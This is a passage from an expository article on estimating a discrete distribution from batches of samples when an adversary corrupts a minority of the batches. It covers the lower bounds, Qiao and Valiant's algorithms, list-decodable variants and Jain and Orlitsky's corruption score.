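# Learning a Discrete Distribution from Batches When Some Batches Are Corrupted

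## The problem and its basic quantities

Learning a discrete distribution from untrusted batches is a problem in statistics and theoretical computer science. The task is to estimate an unknown distribution over a finite set of symbols from many small groups of samples, called batches, each supplied by a different source. Most sources draw their samples from roughly that distribution, but a minority may supply arbitrary data. The problem belongs to robust statistics, the study of estimators that tolerate bad data, which goes back to work by John Tukey and Peter Huber in the 1960s. Qiao and Valiant (2017) posed the batch version in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*.

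Their motivating case was typing on phones. Suppose a company wants to know which words people mean when they type a particular misspelling, or which words tend to follow a given phrase. No single user types enough to answer either question, so the company has to combine many users' data. Users also differ (some have wider fingers), so their samples come from slightly different distributions. And some accounts may belong to people who want the autocorrect to embarrass the company. Qiao and Valiant's precedent was the coordinated linking that in 2006 made George W. Bush's biography the top search result for "miserable failure".

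The problem also arises without malice. Jain and Orlitsky (2019), in *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches*, give the examples of a sensor network with a few faulty sensors and of an author's word frequencies estimated from several long texts, some written by another person. Chen, Li and Moitra (2019), in *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, add a case with no bad data, in which an economist pools purchase records from many different groups to estimate one demand curve and wants assurance that no small share of the groups can change the curve much.

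### The formal statement

The estimator receives m batches of n samples each and must learn a target distribution p over k symbols, without being told which batches are corrupted. At least (1−β)m of the batches are honest, meaning that each consists of n independent draws from a distribution within η of p. The honest variation η is zero unless stated otherwise. The remaining batches, at most βm of them, are corrupted. An adversary fills these with arbitrary symbols after seeing every honest batch, so they need not resemble draws from any distribution and can be coordinated with one another.

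The corrupted fraction β must be below one half. If half the batches are corrupted, the adversary can draw them from another distribution q, as honest sources would if q were the target, and no learner can then tell from the data whether the target is p or q.

Some papers change the adversary's powers. *Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy* (Kamath, Majid and colleagues, 2026) starts with m honest batches and lets the adversary choose up to βm of them to overwrite. This adversary is stronger than Qiao and Valiant's because it also chooses which honest batches to remove, such as those that contain a certain symbol most often. A guarantee against it therefore also holds against Qiao and Valiant's. *Federated Differential Privacy with Batch Contamination* (Ng, Berrett and Yu, 2026), which estimates averages rather than whole distributions, uses a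 weaker adversary. Each batch is corrupted independently with probability β, and its contents then come from an arbitrary distribution that cannot depend on the honest samples.

We can represent each batch as a vector of k frequencies, each the share of the batch's samples equal to one symbol. The mean of these vectors over many honest batches is p. *Learning Structured Distributions From Untrusted Batches* (Chen, Li and Moitra, 2020) therefore describes the problem as estimating the mean of a set of vectors when an adversary has chosen some of them.

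Notation varies across the literature, and the same letter can mean opposite things in two papers. The notation here follows Jain and Orlitsky, who kept it in a follow-up, *A General Method for Robust Learning from Batches* (2020).

| Source | Symbols | Samples per batch | Batches | Corrupted fraction | Honest variation | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used here | k | n | m | β | η | p |
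| Qiao and Valiant | n | k | m | ε | η | p |
| Jain and Orlitsky | k | n | m | β | η | p |
| Chen and colleagues, 2019 | n | k | m (N in the proofs) | ε | η | p |
| Chen and colleagues, 2020 | n | k | N | ε | ω | μ |
| Kamath and colleagues | k | m | n | η | ω | μ |

In Kamath and colleagues' paper, β is the probability that the algorithm fails and is unrelated to corruption. Qiao and Valiant's theorems, like Jain and Orlitsky's, measure error in L1 distance, which is the sum over all symbols of the absolute differences in probability. This distance is twice the measure used below.

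### Total variation distance and subset masses

For a set S of symbols, write p(S) for the total probability that p gives to S, its subset mass. The total variation distance between p and q is the largest disagreement between them over any set:

TV(p, q) = max over S of |p(S) − q(S)| = ½ Σ |p(i) − q(i)|.

The two expressions agree because p and q differ most on the set of symbols to which p gives more mass than q. For example, let p = (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and let q be uniform on the same four symbols. Here that set contains the first two symbols, which together have mass 0.7 under p and 0.5 under q, so the distance is 0.2. The absolute differences add up to 0.4, and half of that is also 0.2.

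An estimate can be close to p on every symbol and still be far from it in total variation distance. Let p be uniform over 1,000 symbols, each with probability 0.001, and suppose an estimate gives 0.0015 to half of them and 0.0005 to the other half. Each symbol is off by only 0.0005, but the first half has total probability 0.75 under the estimate and 0.5 under p, so the total variation distance is 0.25. Canonne (2020) shows in *A short note on learning discrete distributions* that learning every symbol's probability to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² samples regardless of the alphabet size k, while learning the distribution to total variation distance ε takes on the order of k/ε².

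By definition, an estimate that has every subset's mass right to within τ is within τ of p in total variation. The problem can therefore be approached one subset at a time. For a subset S, replacing each sample by 1 if it falls in S and by 0 if it does not turns each honest batch into n flips of a coin with bias p(S). The task is then to learn that bias despite the corrupted batches. Qiao and Valiant's first algorithm does this for every subset, then searches for a distribution whose subset masses are all close to the estimates. If each estimate is within τ of the true mass, and the distribution's mass on each subset is within τ of the estimate, then the distribution is within 2τ of p. The drawback is that there are 2^k subsets, a number with more than 300 digits when there are 1,000 symbols.

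### What one honest batch gives for one subset

A batch's estimate of p(S) is the share of its samples that fall in S. In an honest batch each sample falls in S with probability p(S), so the share has mean p(S). A single 0-or-1 outcome has variance p(S)(1−p(S)), and averaging n independent ones divides this by n. The share's variance is therefore

p(S)(1−p(S))/n.

If p(S) = 0.5 and n = 100, the variance is 0.0025 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so a typical honest batch has between 45 and 55 of its 100 samples in S. For a subset with p(S) = 0.1, the standard deviation is 0.03. The variance is never more than 1/(4n), and for a given n it depends only on p(S), which Jain and Orlitsky later use to find corrupted batches.

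Large deviations are rare, and how rare matters for everything that follows. The estimates are sub-Gaussian, meaning that their tails fall off at least as fast as those of a normal distribution. Formally, a random variable X is sub-Gaussian with variance parameter σ² if, for every real λ,

E[exp(λ(X − E[X]))] ≤ exp(λ²σ²/2).

A normal variable of variance σ² satisfies this with equality. A tail bound follows in two steps. The chance that X exceeds its mean by t or more is at most exp(−λt) times the left-hand side, for any positive λ, by Markov's inequality. Choosing λ = t/σ² then makes the bound exp(−t²/(2σ²)). A 0-or-1 outcome is sub-Gaussian with parameter 1/4 whatever its bias, and the average of n independent ones has parameter 1/(4n). Substituting this, and doubling to cover deviations in both directions, gives Hoeffding's inequality for an honest batch:

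Pr[ |batch's estimate − p(S)| ≥ t ] ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²).

With n = 100, the bound is 0.27 for a deviation of 0.1 and 0.0007 for a deviation of 0.2. It can be computed without knowing p, but it is loose for small deviations. When p(S) = 0.5, a deviation of 0.1 is two standard deviations, and the exact chance of a deviation at least that large is just under 6 percent.

This covers one subset at a time, and Jain and Orlitsky extend it to all subsets at once. For a small fraction ε, if there are at least 12k/ε honest batches, then with probability at least 1 − e^(−k), for every subset S, at most a fraction ε of the honest batches miss p(S) by √(ln(1/ε)/n) or more. When ε = 0.05 and n = 100, this means that at least 95 percent of the honest batches estimate p(S) to within 0.17 for every S. The batches that miss can differ from subset to subset.

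### The error when every batch is honest

With no corruption the obvious estimator is also the right one. The pooled estimate is the average of the batches' frequency lists, which is the same as throwing all nm samples together and counting. Canonne gives a short proof of how well it does. With N samples in all, the estimated probability of symbol i has standard deviation at most √(p(i)/N), and its expected absolute error is no larger than that. Summing over the symbols and halving gives an expected total variation error of at most ½ Σ√p(i) / √N. The sum of the √p(i) is largest when p is uniform, and then equals √k. Hence

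expected error ≤ ½ √(k/(nm)).

No estimator improves on this by more than a constant factor. Jain and Orlitsky cite a 2015 result that the best possible constant for the hardest distributions is about 0.4 instead of ½.

Canonne's second proof bounds the error on every subset, and proofs about corrupted batches follow the same pattern. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the pooled estimate overshoots a given subset's probability by more than ε is at most exp(−2Nε²). The chance that this happens for any of the 2^k subsets is therefore at most 2^k exp(−2Nε²). This is at most a chosen failure probability δ when N ≥ (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2ε²). The number of samples needed grows only linearly in k, even though the number of subsets is exponential, because Hoeffding's bound shrinks exponentially in N.

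For example, suppose k = 1,000, n = 100 and m = 10,000, for a total of one million samples. The expected error is at most 0.016, and the error is below 0.019 with 99 percent probability. With only one batch, the bound on the expected error is 1.6, which is uninformative because total variation distance never exceeds 1. Only the product nm appears in these formulas, because it makes no difference who supplied which sample when every source is honest.

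### Two remedies that fail

Suppose a tenth of the batches are corrupted and the estimator pools all of them. Jain and Orlitsky's example needs just two symbols. The true distribution always produces the first symbol, and the adversary fills its batches with the second. The pooled estimate is (0.9, 0.1), which is wrong by β = 0.1. No other formula applied to the pooled samples can fix this, because the same pool would arise if the true distribution were (0.9, 0.1) and every source were honest. The two possible true distributions are β apart, so any estimator that sees only the pool must be wrong by at least β/2 on one of them. According to Kamath and colleagues, this minimum error rises to β against the overwriting adversary. More data does not lower it. In the case with a million samples, the sampling error of 0.016 is already far below the error that a tenth of the batches could cause.

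Knowing which samples came from the same batch supplies the missing information. If the true distribution is (0.9, 0.1), nearly every batch of 100 has around ten copies of the second symbol. In the attacked data, nine in ten batches have no copies of it, and the rest contain only that symbol. Imitating honest data is much harder for an adversary who can corrupt only whole batches. Qiao and Valiant proved that an estimator that keeps the batches separate can reduce the error to order β/√n.

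Throwing out any batch that lies far from the others, as the example suggests, works when batches are large. Jain and Orlitsky consider three batches, one of them corrupted, and average the two closest to each other. The average has error of order √(k/n), about what a single honest batch achieves. This is small if n is many times k, but in the phone example n is far smaller than k.

Then the method fails even for someone who already knows p. Suppose p is uniform over 1,000 symbols and an honest batch has 100 samples. The batch misses at least 900 symbols, which have total mass at least 0.9 under p, so its frequencies are at distance at least 0.9 from p. For a uniform p over k symbols and a batch of n samples, the distance is at least 1 − n/k, which is close to the maximum of 1 when n is much smaller than k.

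A corrupted batch can also be exactly as far from p as an honest one. For a uniform p and batches this small, the distance depends only on how many different symbols a batch contains, which is typically about 95 for an honest batch. An adversary can pick 95 symbols from one half of the alphabet, S, and repeat a few of them to fill the batch. This batch is at a typical distance from p, but all of its samples fall in S. The share of an honest batch's samples that fall in S has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.05, so the corrupted batch's share is ten standard deviations above the mean.

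Batches cannot be judged one by one, even by checking every subset for such outliers, because every honest batch is an outlier on some subset. For example, an honest batch puts all its mass on the set of symbols it contains, while p puts at most 0.1 there. The other honest batches look normal on that set. Corrupted batches, however, can shift the pooled estimate of p(S) only if they are wrong about the same S in the same direction. This shared error makes the estimates of p(S) vary more across batches than random sampling would explain, and the excess is called the variance gap.

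## What any method can achieve, however slow

Corruption limits accuracy even for an estimator with unlimited batches and computing time. Suppose that two targets p and q are a distance d apart, and that an adversary can choose the corrupted batches so that the data look the same under either target. The estimator then cannot distinguish p from q, and by the triangle inequality any answer it gives is at least d/2 from one of them. The smallest error that an estimator can guarantee (the floor) is therefore at least half the largest distance between two targets that the adversary can make indistinguishable.

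### Disguising one target as another

The attack on pooled samples in the previous section has this form. Its two targets, (1, 0) and (1−β, β), are β apart, so the floor for single samples is at least β/2, or 0.05 when β = 0.1.

The same reasoning extends to batches. Let P and Q be the distributions of one honest batch under two possible targets, and let D be the distribution of all batches, honest and corrupted. Honest batches make up a share 1−β of the data, so D(x) must be at least (1−β)P(x) for every possible batch x if the first target is true, and at least (1−β)Q(x) if the second is. To make the data consistent with both targets, the adversary therefore needs D(x) to be at least (1−β) times the larger of P(x) and Q(x) for every x.

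These larger values add up to 1 + TV(P, Q), because the maximum exceeds P(x) only where Q(x) is larger, and the total excess there is the total variation distance. Since D adds up to 1, a suitable D exists if and only if (1−β)(1 + TV(P, Q)) ≤ 1, which rearranges to

TV(P, Q) ≤ β/(1−β).

When β = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.111. If each batch is a single sample, P and Q are the targets themselves, so the adversary can make two targets 0.111 apart indistinguishable, and the floor rises slightly, to 0.056. With larger batches, two targets must be much closer together for their batch distributions to be within 0.111 of each other.

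### The lower bound for batches

Qiao and Valiant used such a pair to prove that no estimator can guarantee, with probability above one half, a total variation error smaller than

η + β/(2√(2n)),

however many batches it has. Their proof needs only two symbols, so the targets can be coins and a batch can be n flips.

Begin with no honest variation (η = 0). Let γ = β/√(2n), and let the two coins land heads with probability (1−γ)/2 and (1+γ)/2, which puts them γ apart. The next step is to show that the distributions of n flips are at most β apart. Qiao and Valiant go through the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of how much two distributions differ, which simply adds up over independent flips. For one flip of these coins it equals

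γ ln((1+γ)/(1−γ)) ≤ 2γ²/(1−γ) ≤ 4γ².

The first inequality uses ln(1+x) ≤ x, and the second holds because γ is below one half. For n flips the divergence is at most 4nγ². Pinsker's inequality states that total variation distance is at most the square root of half the divergence, so the two batch distributions are at most

√(2nγ²) = γ√(2n) = β

apart. This is less than β/(1−β), so the adversary can disguise one coin as the other.

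The proof also constructs the corrupted batches explicitly. Let A(x) be the larger of P(x) and Q(x) for each sequence x of n flips, and let a be the sum of A over all sequences, which is at most 1+β and hence at most 1/(1−β). The adversary's aim is to make the whole data set follow the distribution A/a under either target. When P describes the honest batches, the corrupted batches must therefore follow

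N(x) = [A(x)/a − (1−β)P(x)] / β,

and when Q does, the same formula applies with Q in place of P. N is a genuine probability distribution. Its entries add up to (1 − (1−β))/β = 1, and none is negative, because 1/a is at least 1−β and A(x) is at least P(x). The data are now identical under two targets that are γ apart, so the floor is at least γ/2 = β/(2√(2n)).

With β = 0.1 and n = 100, the two coins land heads with probabilities 0.4965 and 0.5035. The floor is about 0.0035, a fourteenth of the 0.05 floor for single samples. The corrupted batches look ordinary. By symmetry, the data as a whole average 50 heads per batch whichever coin is the true one. If it is the 0.4965 coin, the corrupted batches must average 53.2 heads to produce that overall average. Honest batches average 49.6 heads with a standard deviation of 5, so an average corrupted batch is less than one standard deviation above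 their mean.

For these numbers, the proof is loose by a factor of about two. The exact distance between the two distributions of 100 flips is 0.056, but the adversary could disguise a distance of 0.111. Coins with heads probabilities of about 0.493 and 0.507 reach that limit, which raises the lower bound to 0.007.

Variation in the honest sources raises the floor by η. If the honest batches stay the same but the targets move outward, to heads probabilities (1−γ)/2 − η and (1+γ)/2 + η, every honest source still draws from a distribution within η of its target, as the model permits. The targets are now γ + 2η apart, and half of that distance, γ/2 + η, is the full bound. Larger batches don't reduce the η term. If every honest phone user's typing deviates from the target in the same direction, larger batches only give a more precise estimate of the shifted distribution. With η = 0.01 in the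 example, the floor becomes 0.0135, and corruption accounts for only about a quarter of it.

The adversary in this proof needs to know the target, but it does not look at the honest batches, and it draws every corrupted batch independently from one fixed distribution. The bound therefore holds against the weaker adversary in Ng, Berrett and Yu's work, whose corrupted batches cannot depend on the honest samples. It also holds for any larger alphabet, since a distribution over k symbols can assign zero probability to all but two of them.

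### Why the distance between batches grows like √n

The √n in the floor reflects how quickly batches from two different sources become distinguishable as they get larger. If two nearly fair coins have heads probabilities that differ by γ, their expected numbers of heads over n flips differ by nγ. The number of heads in a batch typically strays from its expectation by about √n/2, so the difference is 2γ√n times this noise. The total variation distance between the two batch distributions is about 0.8γ√n when γ√n is small, and it levels off as it approaches its maximum of 1.

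To keep the batch distributions within β/(1−β) of each other as n grows, the adversary has to choose coins whose difference shrinks like 1/√n. Hiding a fixed difference requires corrupting a growing share of the batches.

This distance also determines how well anyone can guess the coin from one honest batch. If the two coins are equally likely, the best possible guess is right with probability ½(1 + TV). For 100 flips of the 0.4965 and 0.5035 coins, that probability is 53 percent. Many honest batches together would easily identify the coin, but the adversary only has to cancel the slight evidence that each one gives.

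The divergence calculation shows that the batch distributions are at most γ√(2n) apart. To prove that an estimator can come near the floor, Qiao and Valiant also needed a lower bound on this distance for any two distributions over any number of symbols. They proved that if p and q are at least d apart, with d below 1/(15√n), then their batch distributions are at least d√n/15 apart.

The proof first reduces the problem to coins. It relabels each symbol as heads if p gives it at least as much probability as q does, and as tails otherwise. The two coins' probabilities of heads differ by TV(p, q), because the symbols labelled heads form a set on which p and q differ most. Relabelling discards information, so it cannot increase the distance between the batch distributions. A lower bound on that distance for the coins therefore also holds for p and q.

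For the coins, Qiao and Valiant compare the chance of getting at most t heads, where t is close to the number expected from the coin with the lower heads probability. As a function of the heads probability x, this chance has slope

−n · C(n−1, t) · x^t · (1−x)^(n−1−t),

where C(n−1, t) is the number of ways to choose t flips out of n−1. Near x = t/(n−1) the size of this slope is at least of order √n, by Stirling's approximation. Raising x by d therefore lowers the chance by at least d√n/15.

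Distances can also grow faster than √n. Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions*, give a formula that is correct up to constant factors. For n flips of two coins with heads probabilities x and y, the distance is of order

min{ 1, n|x−y|, √n|x−y| / √((x+y)(2−x−y)) }.

For nearly fair coins, the denominator is close to 1 and the distance between the batch distributions grows roughly as √n. If heads is rare for both coins, the denominator is small and the distance can grow in proportion to n. Suppose one coin never lands heads and the other lands heads with probability 0.001. A batch of 100 flips contains at least one head 9.5 percent of the time with the second coin and never with the first, so the batch distributions are 0.095 apart. For two nearly fair coins whose heads probabilities also differ by 0.001, the batch distributions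 are only about 0.008 apart after 100 flips.

Nearly fair coins are therefore the adversary's best case. With β = 0.1 and n = 100, it can disguise one nearly fair coin as another whose heads probability differs by 0.014. It can disguise a coin that never lands heads only as one whose heads probability is at most 0.0012. The floor is for the worst target. Some targets may allow a smaller error, but a guarantee for all targets has to assume the slower growth. *On the tensorization of the variational distance* (Kontorovich, 2024) proves that bounds using only the distance between single samples must leave a gap of order √n between the smallest and largest possible distance for n samples.

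Avital and colleagues also show that the order of samples within honest batches carries no information here. Two distributions of symbol counts are as far apart as the corresponding distributions of ordered batches, so an estimator can reduce each batch to its symbol frequencies without making two targets harder to distinguish.

### An algorithm that reaches the floor

Qiao and Valiant's first algorithm achieves error of order η + β/√n, which matches the lower bound up to a constant factor. It estimates the mass of every subset of symbols and then finds a distribution that agrees with all the estimates, as described in the previous section. The difficult part is estimating the mass p(S) of a single subset S to within order β/√n, because the corrupted batches can shift the average by β.

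For a given S, the algorithm counts how many of each batch's n samples fall in S and records the share of batches with each count from 0 to n. Without honest variation, the counts in honest batches follow a binomial distribution, which is the distribution of the number of heads in n flips of a coin with heads probability p(S). With honest variation, they follow a mixture of binomials whose heads probabilities are all within η of p(S). Corrupted batches make up at most a share β of this histogram.

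The algorithm therefore searches for binomial mixtures that nearly fit the histogram. It steps through overlapping windows of heads probabilities, each 4η wide, and checks whether some mixture of binomials with heads probabilities in the window is within total variation distance 2β of the histogram. Restricting the heads probabilities to a grid with spacing β/n turns each check into a linear program, which standard methods solve efficiently. The estimate of p(S) is the midpoint of a window that passes. If every source draws from exactly the same distribution, the algorithm can still use a small positive η, such as β/√n, without changing the order of the error.

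A tolerance of 2β is enough for the right window to pass, because corrupted batches add at most β to the distance, random fluctuation among the honest batches adds β/2, and rounding to the grid adds β/2. A window far from p(S) cannot pass. The mixture for any window that passes is within 2β of the histogram, as is the true honest mixture, so the two are within 4β of each other. Qiao and Valiant's lower bound on the distance between coins also covers mixtures. If every heads probability in one mixture is at least d below every one in the other, the mixtures are at least d√n/15 apart. So d is at most 60β/√n for any window that passes, and the estimate is within 3η + 60β/√n of p(S).

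The condition β < 1/900 also comes from this argument. The bound for mixtures requires d to be less than 1/(15√n), and 60β/√n is below that only if β < 1/900.

Fitting the whole histogram limits the adversary more than using the average does. Suppose the adversary fills its batches entirely with symbols from S. The average share of samples in S then rises by up to β, but in the histogram those batches form a separate lump at the count n, where a binomial centred near np(S) has almost no probability. Leaving the lump unfitted adds β to the distance, which the tolerance allows. To shift the estimate, the adversary has to make the histogram resemble another binomial, and with a share β of the batches it can do this only for one whose heads probability is within order β/√n of p(S).

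A second linear program combines the estimates for the subsets. Its variables are the symbols' probabilities, and its constraints require the distribution's mass on every S to be within 3η + 60β/√n of the estimate for S. The target p meets all these constraints, so a solution exists, and any solution is within 6η + 120β/√n of p.

The number of batches required is of order (k + n + ln(1/δ))/β², where δ is the allowed probability of failure. The n/β² term comes from learning a histogram with n+1 entries to within β/2, just as learning a distribution over k symbols to within ε takes on the order of k/ε² samples. The k/β² term ensures that the histograms are accurate for all 2^k subsets at once. The running time is exponential in k and polynomial in everything else. An alphabet of 20 symbols has about a million subsets, which a computer can handle, but one of 1,000 symbols has far too many.

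The constants in this guarantee are large. Pooling all the samples gives an error of at most β, apart from sampling error and honest variation, so the guarantee of 120β/√n is smaller only if n exceeds 14,400. With β = 0.001 and n = 100, the guarantee is 0.012, while pooling achieves 0.001 and the floor is about 0.00004. Qiao and Valiant wrote that the limit of 1/900 on β can be relaxed slightly at the expense of readability. Their theorem therefore establishes how the best possible error scales with β and n, but it gives little information about the error on a data set of ordinary size.

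Jain and Orlitsky also objected to the number of batches the guarantee requires when n is much larger than k. With k = 2 symbols and n = 100, it requires on the order of 102/β² batches. Sampling error alone falls to β/√n with on the order of 2/β² batches, about fifty times fewer.

To avoid checking every subset, Qiao and Valiant suggested either searching efficiently for a constraint that a proposed solution violates or estimating the masses of only a modest number of random subsets. A number of subsets proportional to k would be enough if the errors in those estimates were independent, but it would take exponentially many if an adversary could choose every error freely. The errors from corrupted batches fall somewhere between these cases, because each corrupted batch affects the estimates of all subsets at once.

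### Other slow methods

*Resilience* (Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant, 2017) gives a much shorter argument for an error close to the lower bound. It calls a set of data points resilient if deleting any small share of them barely moves the average. The method searches for any resilient group of (1−β)m batches and returns its average. This group need not be the honest one, but any two resilient groups of that size share at least (1−2β)m batches. Deleting the unshared batches barely moves either group's average, so the two averages are close to each other.

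Deleting a share β of the honest batches can shift their average estimate of p(S) by order β√(log(1/β)/n). The shift is largest when the deleted batches are those with the most samples in S, and sub-Gaussian tails put those about √(log(1/β)/n) above the mean. The shift exceeds the lower bound by a factor of √log(1/β), as do the errors of fast algorithms. Qiao and Valiant's fit avoids this factor because it uses the exact shape of the binomial distribution, whereas the resilience argument uses only its thin tails. Searching through all groups of batches also takes exponential time.

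Qiao and Valiant's second algorithm has a running time exponential in n instead of k, and it requires η = 0. It records how often each possible sequence of n symbols occurs as a batch in an n-dimensional array, or tensor, with k^n entries. If every batch were honest, each entry would be close to the product of its symbols' probabilities. A tensor made of such products has rank one, so the algorithm looks for a rank-one tensor close to the observed one. It generates candidates recursively, starting with the distribution of the first sample in each batch. Then, for each symbol, it keeps only the batches that begin with that symbol, removes their first sample and repeats the procedure. Either the first samples of the corrupted batches roughly follow p, in which case the distribution of first samples across all batches is a good estimate, or the adversary underuses some symbol, and a smaller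 share of the batches that begin with it are corrupted. The algorithm picks the candidate whose rank-one tensor is closest to the data.

Finding the best rank-one approximation is NP-hard for general tensors with three or more dimensions, but Qiao and Valiant can do it here because the data are already close to a rank-one tensor. The method suits very small batches, since even three samples from 1,000 symbols give a tensor with a billion entries. With n = 100 the tensor has 10^300 entries, about as many as there are subsets of 1,000 symbols, so neither algorithm is practical for the phone example.

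Even when most batches are honest, a list of candidates can be more accurate than any single answer. With enough batches, at least one candidate on the list is within order β/n of p, which for large n is far below the floor. This does not contradict the lower bound, because the data are not enough to identify that candidate. Choosing the one that fits best brings the guarantee back to order β/√n.

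### When at least half the batches are corrupted

Under the rule for disguises, the adversary can disguise more pairs of distributions as β approaches one half. When β = 0.4, the limit β/(1−β) is 0.67, which with n = 100 lets the adversary disguise a coin with a heads probability of about 0.45 as one with about 0.55. When β = 0.5, the limit is 1, which every pair of distributions meets. Larger batches do not help here, because true and forged batches are symmetric, as noted in the previous section. If the true and the false target have no symbols in common, any single answer is at least 0.5 from one of them.

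Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, asked whether such symmetries are the only obstacle. If so, an estimator could still produce a short list of answers, at least one of which is accurate. Balcan, Blum and Vempala introduced this idea, called list-decodable learning, in 2008. Let α = 1−β be the honest fraction. If α = 1/4, the adversary can divide its batches equally among three false targets, so a list guaranteed to contain an accurate answer must have an entry near each of the three and near the true target. In general, the list needs about 1/α entries.

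Steinhardt and colleagues show that a list of about twice that length is enough. They divide as many batches as possible into separate resilient groups of at least αm/2 batches each, so there are at most 2/α groups, and they list the average of each group. The honest batches must overlap substantially with at least one group, because otherwise the leftover honest batches would form another resilient group. The average of the overlapping group is close to p. Combining this with the resilience of the honest batches gives an error of order √(log(1/α)/n).

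There is also a polynomial-time version for discrete distributions, which works if there are at least as many honest batches as symbols. Each run returns one estimate, and with probability of order α its error is at most about 1/(α√n), up to logarithmic factors in k and 1/α. Repeated runs produce a list of estimates. If a quarter of the batches are honest and there are n = 10,000 samples per batch, the formula gives 0.04 before those factors and constants. An estimate from a single honest batch of that size over 1,000 symbols would have an error of up to 0.16, and we would not know which batch to trust. With n = 100 the formula gives 0.4, which is of little use.

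Qiao and Valiant also suggested extending their second algorithm, but did not work this out. If each group of corrupted batches imitates honest draws from its own false target, the table of sequences is approximately a sum of 1/α rank-one tensors, and the extended algorithm might recover all of them. Kamath and colleagues' 2026 algorithm for the original problem does not cover this case, because it assumes the corrupted fraction is below a small constant.

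More recent work on lists from batches concerns linear regression, in which each sample pairs d measurements with an outcome and the aim is to find the d coefficients that best predict it. When most samples are bad and they arrive individually rather than in batches, the known algorithms take time exponential in 1/α, and there is evidence that broad classes of algorithms cannot avoid this. *Efficient List-Decodable Regression using Batches* (Das, Jain and colleagues, 2022) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that works once each batch has on the order of 1/α samples, up to logarithmic factors. It returns a list of order 1/α² coefficient vectors, one of which is close to the true coefficients.

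Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Batch List-Decodable Linear Regression via Higher Moments*, reduced both the batch size and the list size. For any constant c > 0, their algorithm uses batches of order α^(−c) samples and returns a list of order 1/α, the best possible. If one batch in a hundred is honest, choosing c = 1/2 lowers the batch size from about 100 to about 10, ignoring constants. However, the number of batches grows as a power of d and n that increases with 1/c, and the algorithm needs stronger assumptions about how the measurements are distributed. There is evidence that no comparably efficient algorithm works with batches much smaller than log(1/α). In regression, batches therefore make feasible a computation that otherwise seems infeasible, while for discrete distributions with an honest majority they mainly improve accuracy.

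A little trusted data can turn a list into a single answer. Charikar and colleagues call this the semi-verified model, in which the learner also has a few samples known to come from the target. They expect that choosing from a list of L candidates needs only on the order of log L verified samples. Conversely, a method that needs r verified samples can produce a list without them, by running on many groups of r samples drawn at random from the untrusted data. Each group is entirely honest with probability about α^r, so a list of order (1/α)^r answers is likely to contain a good one. With α = 1/4 and r = 3, that means a few hundred groups at most.

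*A Data Prism* (Meister and Valiant, 2017) studies a related problem in which workers each judge the truth of a random selection of statements and only a fraction α of the workers are reliable. The number of verified answers required depends on α and the desired accuracy, but not on the number of statements.

In the batch problem, a single verified batch can rule out most false candidates. Suppose each batch has n = 100 samples, one candidate is nearly right, and another differs from it by 0.2 on some subset S. The share of the verified batch that falls in S has a standard deviation of at most 0.05, so it is closer to the wrong candidate's probability for S only about 2 percent of the time. A phone company that suspected most of its accounts could therefore use the typing of a few of its own employees to choose among the candidates.

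## How far corrupted batches can move the pooled estimate

Qiao and Valiant's slow estimator fits the whole histogram of batch counts for each subset. Jain and Orlitsky instead delete suspicious batches and pool the rest, so the accuracy of their estimate depends on how far the remaining corrupted batches can move the average.

For one subset S, this is simple arithmetic. Suppose that the honest batches' estimates average exactly p(S), and that the corrupted batches, a share β of the total, have estimates averaging p(S) + d. The pooled estimate is then

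(1−β)·p(S) + β·(p(S) + d) = p(S) + βd.

When β = 0.1, n = 100 and p(S) = 0.5, the frequency of S in an honest batch has a standard deviation of 0.05. If the frequency in every corrupted batch is 0.55, one standard deviation too high, the pooled estimate rises by only 0.005. It rises by 0.02 if that frequency is 0.7, and by 0.05 if it is 1.0.

The frequency of S in an honest batch has standard deviation at most 1/(2√n). Corrupted batches within one standard deviation of p(S) move the estimate by at most β/(2√n), which is of the same order as the error that no method can avoid. To do more damage, the adversary has to place many batches, not just a few, far outside the honest spread. If the frequency of S is 1.0 in a tenth of the corrupted batches and 0.5 in the rest, the estimate rises by 0.005, the same as when the frequency is 0.55 in all of them.

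### The corruption score

An estimator that knew p(S) could simply measure each batch's distance from it. Jain and Orlitsky use the median of all m batches' estimates instead. Write x_b(S) for the share of batch b's samples that fall in S, med(S) for the median of these shares, and

L = √(ln(6e/β)/n),

where e is 2.718. The corruption score of batch b on S is

- 0, if |x_b(S) − med(S)| ≤ 3L;
- (x_b(S) − med(S))², otherwise.

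The score of a collection of batches on S is the sum of its members' scores.

The average of all the batches is a poor estimate of p(S), because corrupted batches can move it by an amount that does not shrink as n grows. The median is much harder to move. If a tenth of the batches have value 1.0, the median of all the batches is roughly the 56th percentile of the honest ones, or 0.507 in the example. It would be the same if those batches had value 0.7, since the median depends on how many batches lie above it, not how far above. Larger batches bring the percentiles of the honest batches closer together, so the median's error shrinks like 1/√n.

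The cutoff at 3L keeps ordinary honest batches from adding too much to the total score. Each honest batch has an expected squared distance from p(S) of up to 1/(4n), so without the cutoff their total could reach about 0.25m/n. Jain and Orlitsky's proof allows a total honest score of only βmL², which is 0.0097m/n when β = 0.001. The honest total could therefore be about 26 times this limit, and deleting batches in proportion to their scores would remove many honest ones.

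The constants make the cutoff loose. With n = 100 and β = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.68, but a batch's frequency can differ from 0.5 by at most 0.5. With n = 10,000, the cutoff is 0.068, while the standard deviation of an honest batch's frequency is 0.005.

### Three conditions on the honest batches

Jain and Orlitsky assume nothing about the contents of the corrupted batches. Their proof relies on three conditions that must each hold for every subset S.

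The median must be close to the true subset mass:

|med(S) − p(S)| ≤ √(ln 6/n).

The honest batches' mean and variance must also be stable under deletion. If G is any group containing at least a share 1 − β/6 of the honest batches, then

|average over G of x_b(S) − p(S)| ≤ (β/2)·L, and

|average over G of (x_b(S) − p(S))² − p(S)(1−p(S))/n| ≤ 6βL².

The deletions matter because an algorithm that removes suspicious batches will also remove some honest ones. Which honest batches it removes depends on the data, so the condition must hold for the worst possible choice.

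Finally, the honest batches together must have a low score on every S, at most

κ = βmL².

This allowance for honest batches, κ, equals the total squared distance of βm batches that each lie L from the median. Jain and Orlitsky measure corruption in units of κ. If a collection's score is many times κ, it must contain corrupted batches far from the median.

### Why order k/(β² log(1/β)) batches are enough

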